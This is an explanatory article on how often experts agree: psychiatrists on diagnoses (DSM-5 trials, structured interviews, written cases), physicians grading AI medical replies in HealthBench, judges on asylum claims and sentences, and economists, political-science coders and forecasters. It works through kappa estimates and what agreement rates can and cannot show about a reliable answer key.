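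The Houston researchers had also put 57 of the patients who were interviewed twice in a "depression" group, because a clinician at the site had judged that they currently had the disorder. Neither of the trial's two clinicians diagnosed depression in 29 of them. DSM-5 left the criteria for depression unchanged, so new wording can't explain the disagreement.

For some diagnoses, agreement differed widely between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so the pooled kappa of 0.56 doesn't describe agreement at either site. Kappa for mild neurocognitive disorder was 0.76 at Mayo and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Regier and colleagues advise caution with the pooled kappas for such diagnoses because the sites' confidence intervals don't overlap.

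They suggest that overlapping disorders caused much of the disagreement about depression. Suppose one clinician in Houston diagnosed a patient with PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another thought PTSD accounted for all the symptoms. The two would agree only about PTSD. That fits the Houston results, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD but much lower for depression and alcohol use disorder.

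But kappa for depression was also 0.28 in the trials with children, so the problem is not confined to veterans with PTSD. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls the low figure "obviously a problem". It notes that the criteria cover a very wide range of illness, from severely disabled patients to many people who never seek treatment.

### Did the trials set the bar too low?

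A year before the results appeared, leaders of the DSM-5 task force argued in a journal commentary that a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed out that two doctors in other specialties who examined the same patient often agreed no better. Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012) objected that the commentary asked readers to accept levels of unreliability that had historically been "clearly unacceptable".

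Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, note that leading researchers in the 1970s considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 trials called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". The DSM-5 results also looked worse than those of the DSM-III trials, which had reported an overall kappa of 0.72. For schizophrenia, kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

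The designers replied that they had tested the manual under ordinary clinical conditions. Regier and colleagues point out that many diagnoses in the DSM-III trials had fewer than six patients. They also point out that for a third of patients, both clinicians rated the same interview, which leaves less room for disagreement than separate interviews do. The DSM-IV trials had used selected patients and highly trained interviewers, so the designers expected lower kappas this time.

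This is a good reason not to conclude that psychiatrists had become worse at diagnosis since 1980. But the low figures are just as serious for patients, who get their diagnoses under ordinary conditions. The design also doesn't explain why agreement on depression was so low, since clinicians at the same Houston site, working in the same way, agreed closely about PTSD.

The editorial estimates that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit, but this also depends on which diagnoses it labels reliable. It includes alcohol use disorder, which had a kappa of 0.40 in Houston. A second clinician there would have confirmed only 57% of diagnoses of the disorder.

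The editorial also notes that clinicians in the trials had to make a diagnosis after a single interview, with little information from other sources. In practice, clinicians can change a diagnosis as they get to know the patient, and the trials did not test whether that improves agreement.

### Structured interviews

Agreement is higher when clinicians have less freedom in how they reach a diagnosis. In a structured interview, the interviewer reads out set questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into diagnoses. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie et al., 2026) combined studies that interviewed the same people twice. The average kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses*. For depressive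 disorders, it was about 0.63, according to *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a post by NovoPsych, which sells psychological assessment software. That is more than twice the figure from the DSM-5 trials.

Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, show that consistent diagnosis can require little clinical experience. They had 60 volunteers interviewed twice, about nine days apart, and the second interviewer did not know the first interview's results. The 25 interviewers were psychologists and students with an average age of 26, who had completed several days of training. The two interviews agreed for 90% of volunteers on whether they had ever had major depression (kappa = 0.77). When one interview produced the diagnosis, the other did so 85% of the time.

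The choice of participants probably explains part of the difference from the DSM-5 trials. Most of Hoyer and colleagues' volunteers were university students, and only about half had ever been treated for a mental, psychosomatic or substance use problem. The volunteers may also have remembered their earlier answers, although the researchers asked them to disregard these.

Regier and colleagues also point out that doctors can reliably identify a fever even though it doesn't show which disease a patient has. A structured interview could similarly produce the same answer twice and still miss something an experienced psychiatrist would have noticed.

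### The same written case, different diagnoses

Structured interviews standardise both the questions and the rules for turning answers into diagnoses. Boberg and colleagues standardised only the information about the patient, by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from 30 diagnoses, some of which the researchers later grouped together.

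Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Psychiatrists had a slightly higher alpha (0.50) than trainees (0.45), but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors with more years of experience did not agree significantly more often either.

Agreement depended heavily on the case. 94% of doctors recognised the case of bipolar disorder and 88% the case of depression, but doctors were split on the four cases that the researchers had written or chosen to represent schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder. The published percentages imply that pairs of doctors agreed about 32% of the time on those four cases and about 72% on the other five.

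Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement in everyday practice is probably lower than 55%, because clinicians also have to draw out the information themselves. That may be true, but the 55% depends on their choice of cases, and would have been higher if fewer of the nine had involved schizophrenia. The near-consensus on the written case of depression suggests that psychiatrists can agree about a clear example. Many patients in the DSM-5 trials had several disorders at once, which could be why agreement was so much lower there.

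Doctors who missed the reference diagnosis often chose the same alternative. In one schizophrenia case, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. In another, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. In *ChemExplain*, by contrast, chemists' wrong answers to the chemistry questions were scattered almost at random. If Boberg and colleagues had used the most popular diagnosis as the reference answer, it would not have been schizophrenia in either case.

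The reference diagnoses may still have been right. The doctors used ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, which gives some disorders precedence when a patient has symptoms of several. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on obvious symptoms, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. But the researchers had not told the doctors to apply the criteria systematically, and they describe their reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison rather than definitive truth.

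### Physicians marking an AI's medical advice

Cotra's plan for sandwiching experiments on medical advice depends on clinicians largely agreeing about which advice is good. The best large test of that assumption comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. In HealthBench, a language model, GPT-4.1, scores AI replies to health questions against written criteria, such as whether the reply refers an emergency to a doctor or asks for missing information. Physicians scored many of the same replies to check the model's scores.

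*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. In each of the 29,511 cases, physicians read a conversation and an AI's reply, then marked whether the reply met one criterion. Of these cases, 94% had two physicians each, and most of the rest had three to five.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though the criterion told them what to look for in the reply. The rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about how the reply expressed uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about whether it sought more context, and was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals.

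The published figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. The physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met. If each of them did so at that rate regardless of the reply, two would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. Treating the 22.5% as the rate at which pairs disagreed gives:

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This slightly understates agreement, because a case with three or more physicians counts as a disagreement if even one dissents. Borgohain and Mariathas also estimate that 22.0% of pairs of physicians disagreed, which raises kappa to 0.38.

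Both estimates assume that all the physicians were equally lenient and that one chance rate applies to every criterion. The first assumption is nearly true, because differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The second raises the estimates, because physicians passed some criteria much more often than others. Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation, and removing that share leaves a kappa of about 0.25 for physicians applying the same criterion to different replies.

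The psychiatric doctors' raw agreement on written cases was lower (55% against 78%), but they had many more diagnoses to choose from, and their chance-corrected agreement was higher. Physicians also agreed much more often about good replies than about bad ones. When one physician marked a criterion as met, another agreed about 85% of the time, compared with only about half the time when the first marked it as not met. A second physician would therefore often not see a fault that an overseer found in medical advice.

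No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

### Do AI graders agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with one another?

Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between physicians in HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, and that agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians fell in the same range. This range can't be simple percent agreement across the cases they analysed, because that averaged 77.5%.

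It probably refers to macro F1, on which physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, however rare one of them is. With two markers, it is the average of their agreement on "met" and on "not met", using de Vet and colleagues' definition of agreement on a category. For HealthBench as a whole, that average is about 0.68. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians.

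Macro F1 is more informative than percent agreement here. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match a physician's mark 77% of the time, almost as often as another physician would, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 therefore did much better than such a grader. But its score only measures agreement with physicians, who often disagreed with one another, so the score doesn't show that its marks were correct.

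Clinicians also agree only moderately when they rate AI answers on a scale. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of language models on medical tasks, in which the ICC between clinicians was 0.43. The corresponding figure for a jury of language models was 0.47.

That small advantage doesn't show that the models judged better than the clinicians, because a jury combines several ratings. If single clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.43, the average of three clinicians' ratings should correlate at about 0.55 with a fourth clinician's ratings. A jury of models at 0.47 could therefore be as good as one clinician but worse than a small panel of clinicians.

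## How often do judges and lawyers agree?

Agreement is harder to measure among judges than among pathologists, who can read the same slide, because two judges rarely hear the same case. Appeals come closest, but an appeal court knows what the first judge decided, often has to defer to it, and sees only the decisions that somebody challenges. Parker (2015), in *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, research shows*, describes a study by David Hausman of Stanford University, which found that US immigration judges who ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues were no more likely to be reversed. Hausman explains that harsh judges issue their orders quickly, before immigrants can find a lawyer and appeal, so many of their decisions never reach the appeal court.

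Researchers have two ways around the problem. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix, so researchers can compare how often each one rules for the applicant. These are real decisions, but no two are on the same case. Researchers can also give many judges the same written file and ask each for a decision, though these decisions have no real consequences.

### What grant rates can show

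Suppose two immigration judges decide the same 100 asylum claims, and one grants 20 while the other grants 76. They must disagree on at least 56% of the claims, because even if the generous judge grants all 20 that the strict judge grants, the generous judge also grants 56 that the strict judge refuses. They could disagree on as many as 96% if they never grant the same claim. In general, if two judges grant shares p and q of the same claims, the share on which they disagree is at least |p − q| and at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller.

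Equal grant rates don't show that judges agree. Two judges who each grant half of all claims might grant the same half, grant opposite halves, or decide at random.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research project that obtains government records, compared the judges who granted asylum most and least often in each of 48 American immigration courts. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, which covers decisions up to 2016, reports that the typical asylum seeker faced a gap of 56.8 percentage points between those two judges' grant rates. That figure is New York's gap, because New York heard about a third of the cases, including the median case. In 12 of the 48 courts, most of them small, the gap was under 10 points.

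Asylum grant rates differ greatly between judges even when the applicants come from the same country. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombians had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. If the two judges' Colombian cases were similar, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of cases had they both decided the same ones.

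More recent figures are even more extreme. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. If the judges at the two extremes had faced similar claims, they would disagree on at least 92% of them. But the figures cover about six years, and random assignment makes caseloads similar only within the same court and period. A judge who served mainly in the early years faced different claims and policies from one who served mainly in the later years. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

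TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) adds that some judges now handle specialised sets of cases, which also makes their rates harder to compare. The gap between a court's two most extreme judges is a poor guide to how much two typical judges differ, particularly in New York, where TRAC compared 79 judges.

The bound doesn't apply unless cases are assigned randomly. According to testimony published by openparliament.ca, one Canadian decision-maker granted 19% of refugee claims in 2017 and another granted 97%. Canada's refugee board assigns claims to members with relevant expertise, so those two may have had very different caseloads. The witness said massive differences remained after accounting for country of origin and other factors, but such adjustments can't account for how convincing each applicant was.

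### Agreement between ordinary pairs of judges

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) extends the argument from two judges to a whole court. A draft of the article uses data on 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. Some judges granted almost no claims, one granted 89%, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. Fischman calculated that two judges picked at random would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims.

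Kappa could be as high as about 0.42 only if the judges granted about half of the claims on average, which would make chance agreement about 50%. It could also be zero.

Rates alone can't narrow that range, but US Supreme Court justices normally all vote on the same cases, so their actual disagreements can be counted. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. With those rates, they could have disagreed anywhere from 33% to 91% of the time. They disagreed 41% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.26. Because the two were at opposite ends of the court and discussed cases with their colleagues before deciding, these figures don't measure how often judges in general agree independently.

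Fischman expects judges to be closer to the lower limit when all the cases concern one area of law, because judges then differ mainly in how strict they are. That would put the New York judges' kappa not far below 0.42. However, asylum officers had already considered these claims and sent on only those they had not approved. This removed the clearest successes, which may have left fewer cases that judges would agree on.

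These figures also mix disagreement about the law with disagreement about the facts. An applicant must have a "well-founded fear of persecution", and judges can differ on what that phrase requires. Judges who agree on its meaning can still differ on whether to believe the applicant.

### Judges who approve the same share of cases

Disagreement is hardest to study between judges with equal approval rates, because there is no gap between their rates to measure. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, solved this by using a court that hears cases in two stages. People refused refugee status in Canada can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the claimant gets a full hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages. At the time of the study, judges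 approved 14% of claimants at the first stage and 44% of those who reached the second.

If two first-stage judges approve the same share of claimants, but those approved by one judge win more often at the hearing, that judge was probably better at picking out strong cases. Norris built a statistical model on such comparisons, in which each judge sees the true strength of a case with some error, and used it to estimate the size of that error.

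The model implies that first-stage judges with nearly equal approval rates disagree on 13.2% of claimants. That sounds low, but two judges who each approved a random 14% would disagree on only 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24%. Kappa is therefore

κ = 1 − 0.132 / 0.241 = 0.45

Norris also estimates that a judge would reject 57.6% of the claimants whom an equally strict colleague had approved. This matches the 13.2% only if the judges in these comparisons approved about 11.5% of claimants, which lowers kappa to 0.35. The best estimate is therefore a kappa of about 0.35 to 0.45 for judges who spend about 70% of their time on refugee cases.

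Judges disagree more when their approval rates differ. Norris estimates that the average disagreement across all pairs of judges is 23.1%, nearly as high as the 24% expected if every judge approved 14% of claimants at random. The comparison is rough, because the average counts every pair equally and one judge approved 70% of claimants.

All these figures assume that first-stage judges make their errors independently. Without that assumption, the model shows only that equally strict judges disagree on at least 3.6% of claimants, so kappa could be above 0.8. Norris defends the assumption by looking for pairs of judges who agreed unusually often, as they would if they shared a legal philosophy, and finds no clear evidence of such pairs. This suggests that judges disagree more because they misread cases than because they hold rival views of the law.

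But the test can't detect an error that all first-stage judges share. A well-written application might persuade every judge on paper and then fail at the hearing. The model would count its approval as one judge's mistake, although every judge would have approved it. If that happens often, judges agree more than Norris estimates.

Other evidence suggests that the model measures something real. Refugee lawyers surveyed by Norris gave opinions of individual judges' ability that correlated highly with the model's estimates of those judges' consistency. Judges also became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. The mistakes harm claimants. Norris estimates that about 11,400 cases would have succeeded between 1995 and 2012 if everyone had received a full hearing, compared with 3,700 under the existing system.

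### Fifty judges, the same defendants

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the files of the same 20 defendants to sentence on paper. The files described real offenders, with names and other identifying details changed. The cases were typical of these courts, and the researchers left out any that a judge had already sentenced.

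In the most serious case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. At least 12 judges chose 15 years or more and at least 12 chose eight years or less, so the disagreement wasn't limited to one or two outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender at all.

Unanimity is a demanding test for more than 40 judges, but the published rankings can be used to estimate how often two of them agreed. The rankings order each offender's sentences by severity and give those at certain positions. For one offender, the sixth most severe of 48 sentences was three months in prison and the twelfth was probation, so between 6 and 11 judges chose prison. Repeating this for all 20 cases shows that two judges agreed on whether to imprison someone between 68% and 78% of the time. Kappa was between about 0.3 and 0.55. Agreement on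 the full sentence was much lower.

Nearly all the judges gave relatively severe sentences in some cases and relatively light ones in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained when they were severe and when they were light. More experienced judges disagreed as much as the rest. The judges of one New York district also disagreed as much, although they met regularly in "sentencing councils" to discuss real cases.

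This is very different from the asylum courts, where some judges grant nearly every claim and others almost none. A judge who is harsh to one offender and lenient to the next can have the same average sentence as a colleague who does the reverse, so comparing averages would miss most of the disagreement in the experiment. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback call differences between judges' average sentences the "tip of the iceberg". They found that the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and tied judges to recommended ranges, significantly reduced those differences. But they say the averages can't show how much judges still disagreed about individual offenders. Two of the three researchers worked for the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines.

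Partridge and Eldridge considered whether judges might behave differently in the experiment, where they worked from a file, heard no lawyers, wrote no reasons and sent nobody to prison. They concluded that the disparity was still a reasonable approximation of what happened in court. The experiment may even have understated it in one respect, because every judge read the same report on the offender, whereas in practice different probation officers might write different ones.

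Parole rules would also have made the difference in time served smaller than the difference in sentences, although they don't make the judges' own decisions any more alike. In the most serious case, the offender would have been eligible for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

Invented cases make the problem of limited information worse. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 federal judges about 16 imaginary bank robberies and frauds. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and the amount of money involved. This let the researchers vary the facts systematically, but they acknowledge that judges might have disagreed less with more information. Two judges who read "a dozen previous arrests" may picture different people. Clancy and colleagues therefore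 treat their figures as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

Neither study asked a judge to sentence the same offender again later, so neither shows how self-consistent the judges were.

### Do hard legal questions have a right answer?

If two chemists choose different explanations for the same reaction, at least one is usually wrong, but when two judges decide the same case differently, it is less clear that either has made a mistake. That depends on whether the law required a particular result, and legal philosophers disagree about how often it does.

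H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules give a clear answer in most cases but not in all. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it may not settle whether a child can bring roller skates. In such cases a judge has to choose, and another judge could choose differently without misreading the law.

Ronald Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986) rejects this picture. Dworkin held that the law includes both rules and the principles behind them, and that the right answer to a hard question is the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could always find that answer. On this view, a right answer exists even when ordinary judges fail to find it, as they often do.

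Dworkin's favourite illustration was an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The law on wills did not mention murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own crime, while the dissent said the court had to follow the will. Dworkin pointed out that both sides argued about what the law already was, and neither said that the law gave no answer and the court was free to invent a rule.

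That is good evidence of how judges think they should argue, but weaker evidence that the law already contained an answer. Courts are supposed to apply existing law, so judges have a reason to present their own choices as what the law required. Fischman (2020), in *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, notes that judges are often reluctant to admit that they make law in hard cases.

Some sceptics go further than Hart and argue that legal rules rarely settle anything. Fischman's earlier article shows what we can learn from court records without first settling this dispute. It separates three quantities that people tend to lump together as "disagreement". Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide the same case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law doesn't require one particular result. Error is the share of cases in which a judge's decision conflicts with a result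 the law requires.

A court can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time, for example if it has two judges who make the same mistake in every case and adds a third who is always right.

Researchers can estimate only inconsistency from decisions alone, but decisions also limit the possible combinations of indeterminacy and error. In an example from Fischman, seven judges with similar caseloads rule for the claimant in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Suppose Dworkin is right that every case has a correct answer. If claimants deserve to win 30% of the time, the judge who rules for them in 10% of cases must be wrong in at least 20%, and the judge who rules for them in 60% must be wrong in at least 30%. The minimum error rates for the seven judges are 20%, 10%, 5%, 0%, 5%, 20% and 30%, which average 12.9%. No other share of deserving claimants would give a lower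 average, because 30% is the median of the judges' rates.

Suppose instead that none of the judges ever makes a mistake. The judges at 10% and 60% must disagree on at least half of the cases, so the law must leave at least half of them open.

The same reasoning gives striking results for the New York asylum court:

| Share of cases that the law leaves open | Lowest possible share of wrong decisions |
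|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 84% | 0% |

If every asylum claim has a right answer, judges got at least one in five of these claims wrong. They can have made no mistakes only if the law did not settle most of the claims. Hart's view that the law is usually clear would also imply a substantial number of errors in this court. Errors here include mistaken findings of fact, such as disbelieving an honest applicant.

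An answer key for legal questions requires that correct answers exist and that someone can know them. Fischman distinguishes between these two conditions. Dworkin argued that an ideal judge, whom he called Hercules, could find the right answer even in hard cases. Even if Dworkin was right, no such judge exists. An ordinary lawyer or judge has to write the reference answer to a disputed question, and colleagues who disagree with it may have equally good reasons.

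Agreement could also mean more in law than in science. Fischman discusses the view that if nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, their decision must be legally correct. Some philosophers defend this view by arguing that law is a social fact, made up partly of what judges accept. Agreement among chemists, by contrast, doesn't affect how a molecule reacts. The argument works best for the meaning of a rule, but it doesn't work for facts, since a whole court can believe a lying witness.

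High agreement is also weak evidence of shared judgment when it comes from outside pressure or a general reluctance to rule for one side. TRAC reports that US immigration judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026 and granted 5.5%. Two judges who each granted 5.5% of the same set of cases would agree on at least 89% of them, even if they never granted asylum in the same case. Percent agreement would therefore be much higher now than when denials were less common, whether or not judges agree any better about who deserves asylum. TRAC cites turnover as one cause of the rise in denials. Over two fiscal years, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal year 2024.

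Stephen Legomsky, a law professor, had warned about this kind of remedy much earlier. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reports that he feared politicians would respond to inconsistent decisions by reining in judges, possibly by firing those whom officials considered outliers. He concluded that unequal justice is sometimes better than the available remedies. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also opposed quotas for judges, but they were more hopeful about training and independent appeals. They disagreed partly because Legomsky thought the law left many asylum cases open, and training can't teach judges an answer that the law doesn't supply.

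### How many cases are easy?

Many judges say that hard cases make up only about 10% of their work. In his 2020 article, Fischman tested that figure against votes in two federal appeal courts, assuming that reasonable judges should not disagree about an easy case. Votes in labour and environmental cases in the District of Columbia were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clearly wrong. But judges hearing asylum appeals in the western states disagreed so widely that many of the cases must have been hard, many of the decisions clearly wrong, or both.

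Appeal judges sit together and discuss their cases, and many prefer not to dissent, so they probably vote the same way more often than they would if they decided alone. The two courts still differ greatly, which suggests that a single figure for agreement among judges would mean little.

Court cases are also a poor sample of legal questions. When the law and the facts are clear, lawyers on both sides can usually predict the result, so their clients have good reason to settle. The disputes that reach court tend to be those where competent lawyers expect different outcomes. Economic models of litigation predict that only hard cases will reach a judge, which is difficult to reconcile with judges' own estimate that 10% of cases are hard. But if the models are even partly right, lawyers answering everyday questions, such as whether a contract needs a signature or when a deadline expires, should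 agree much more often than judges do in court.

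## How often do policy experts agree?

Surveys of policy experts often mix questions about what is true, what will happen and what should be done, but experts seem to disagree about them for different reasons. Two economists who argue about the minimum wage may disagree about how many jobs past increases eliminated, what the next increase will do to unemployment, or whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others. Data can help with the first question, and the second will have an answer in a few years, but neither the data nor that answer will settle the third.

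### What is the case: panels of economists

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly asks leading American economists whether they agree with statements about the economy. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the answers to 80 statements. The panel drew equally from seven top departments, and its members could agree or disagree (strongly or not), say they were uncertain, or give no opinion.

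Only 6% of answers contradicted the consensus, meaning that the economist disagreed when most of those with a view agreed, or the reverse. This definition is generous because it bases the consensus only on economists with a view. For example, one statement said that the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least one percentage point the next year. Nobody agreed, so this counts as a consensus, even though only 54% of the panel disagreed and 41% were uncertain. About a quarter of all answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion". When Gordon and Dahl treated these as a separate answer, 30% of answers differed from the most common one.

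These totals limit how often two panel members could have given the same answer. If every statement had produced the average split, two economists would have agreed 55% of the time (0.695² + 0.245² + 0.06²). Differences between statements raise that figure, but it can't exceed the average share who gave the most common answer, which was 70%. So the agreement rate from the same data could be reported as 94% or as 55% to 70%, depending on whether "I don't know" counts as agreement.

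The panel agreed more on questions that had been studied more. Where there was a large academic literature, "uncertain" answers were 25 percentage points less common than where there was none, and answers that contradicted the consensus were 8 points less common. Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, so these figures are rough. The panel split almost evenly between "agree", "disagree" and "uncertain" on whether fracking would significantly increase American exports, a question with little research behind it and no obvious party line.

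They found no rival camps. Economists from the same department or doctoral programme were no more likely to agree with each other, although economists with the same specialty were more likely to agree. But a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that all panel members had the same chance of giving each answer, partly because some were more willing than others to disagree or admit uncertainty.

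The fracking and Federal Reserve statements are both predictions, so the panel's figures don't isolate agreement about established facts. The panel is also small and elite. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez surveyed members of the American Economic Association for *Consensus among economists 2020* (2024) and found more consensus than in earlier decades, especially on fiscal policy and income distribution. In *Consensus, dissensus, and ideology* (2023), Amarante, Bucheli and Lara found less consensus among economists in Uruguay than in other countries.

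Experts can disagree a lot even when such surveys report "consensus". In the American survey's *Online appendix A*, a question counts as having consensus if two-thirds of economists are on one side or if the relative entropy is at most 0.8. Relative entropy measures how spread out the answers are, from 0 if everyone gives the same one to 1 if every option is equally popular. On a question with three options, a split of 62%, 30% and 8% has a relative entropy of 0.78 and would pass, even though two economists picked at random would give different answers more than half the time.

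### What is the case: experts who rate countries

Political scientists need experts even to describe the present, because no instrument measures how free an election was. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions, usually at least five for each country and year. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) examined V-Dem's question about political killings. Experts rated countries from 1 (the state killed opponents systematically) to 5 (it never did).

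All the experts on Germany rated killings as systematic during the Holocaust and non-existent in recent years. Experts on Russia and Turkey disagreed so much that, for many of the years they rated, the margin of error around their average rating covered the entire scale. Most still saw the same trends. All but one of the Russia experts thought killings were more systematic under Stalin than under the tsars or in the late Soviet period, but they disagreed about what rating to give each period.

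Some of this disagreement is about the scale. One expert may call killings "occasional" (3) where another, with the same picture of events, calls them "frequent" (2). V-Dem's approach is to estimate each expert's use of the scale along with conditions in the country. In the version that allows for the most differences between experts, the probability that an expert gives rating k is

Pr(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ − βz) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − βz)

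Here z is the country's true position on an underlying scale of freedom from political killings, the τs are the expert's own cut-offs between neighbouring ratings, and β is the expert's reliability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the expert's random error into a probability.

Suppose that z is 0 and two experts both have a reliability of 1, but the first puts the cut-off between "frequent" and "occasional" at −0.5 and the second puts it at 0.5. The first has a 69% chance of choosing "occasional" or better, and the second has a 31% chance. They would both choose "occasional" or better, or both choose "frequent" or worse, only 43% of the time, even though they perceive the country equally well. Percent agreement counts the effect of their different cut-offs as disagreement, but the model can correct for it.

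An expert's reliability, β, determines how strongly their ratings depend on a country's true level, z. With a cut-off of 0 and a β of 1, an expert has an 84% chance of giving the higher rating to a country at z = 1 and a 16% chance for a country at z = −1. With a β of 0.1, those chances are 54% and 46%, so the rating carries almost no information about the country and the model gives it little weight. One Russia expert rated the Stalinist period as the freest from political killings. Marquardt and Pemstein's estimates for Russia became much more precise once the model could give that expert's ratings less weight.

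The model can separate the effect of an expert's strictness from that of a country's violence only if some experts rate more than one country. V-Dem encourages this, but its experts on political killings rated only about two countries on average. To compensate, the model assumes that experts on the same country tend to use similar cut-offs.

In simulations, models that allowed for both kinds of difference recovered the true values better than simple averages when experts differed, and about equally well when they didn't. The model assumes that the average expert is unbiased after correcting for how each expert uses the scale, so it would discount a lone dissenter who was right.

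A simpler remedy is to report the median. In *When Experts Disagree*, Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2020) found that the median or the most common rating beat the average in most of their simulations. If four experts rate a country 5 and one rates it 1, the average is 4.2 but the median is still 5.

### What will happen

Predictions have an advantage over ratings of past killings. Once the outcome is known, researchers can use it to score the people who disagreed, without needing an expert to write a reference answer.

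In the best-known study of this kind, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock scored them partly on calibration. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

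Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Thinking style separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, but ideology and qualifications did not. Experts who drew on many sources and often said "however" had modest predictive skill, while those who applied one big idea everywhere did worse than chance. Gardner and Tetlock think that expertise beyond that of an attentive newspaper reader adds very little to political and economic forecasts. If so, a panel chosen by job title may agree closely on its forecasts but have little predictive skill.

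Agreement can also fail to develop when people have months to argue. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later *What did forecasters get right and wrong* report these forecasts, among others:

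| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% | Unknown |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% | Unknown |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened |
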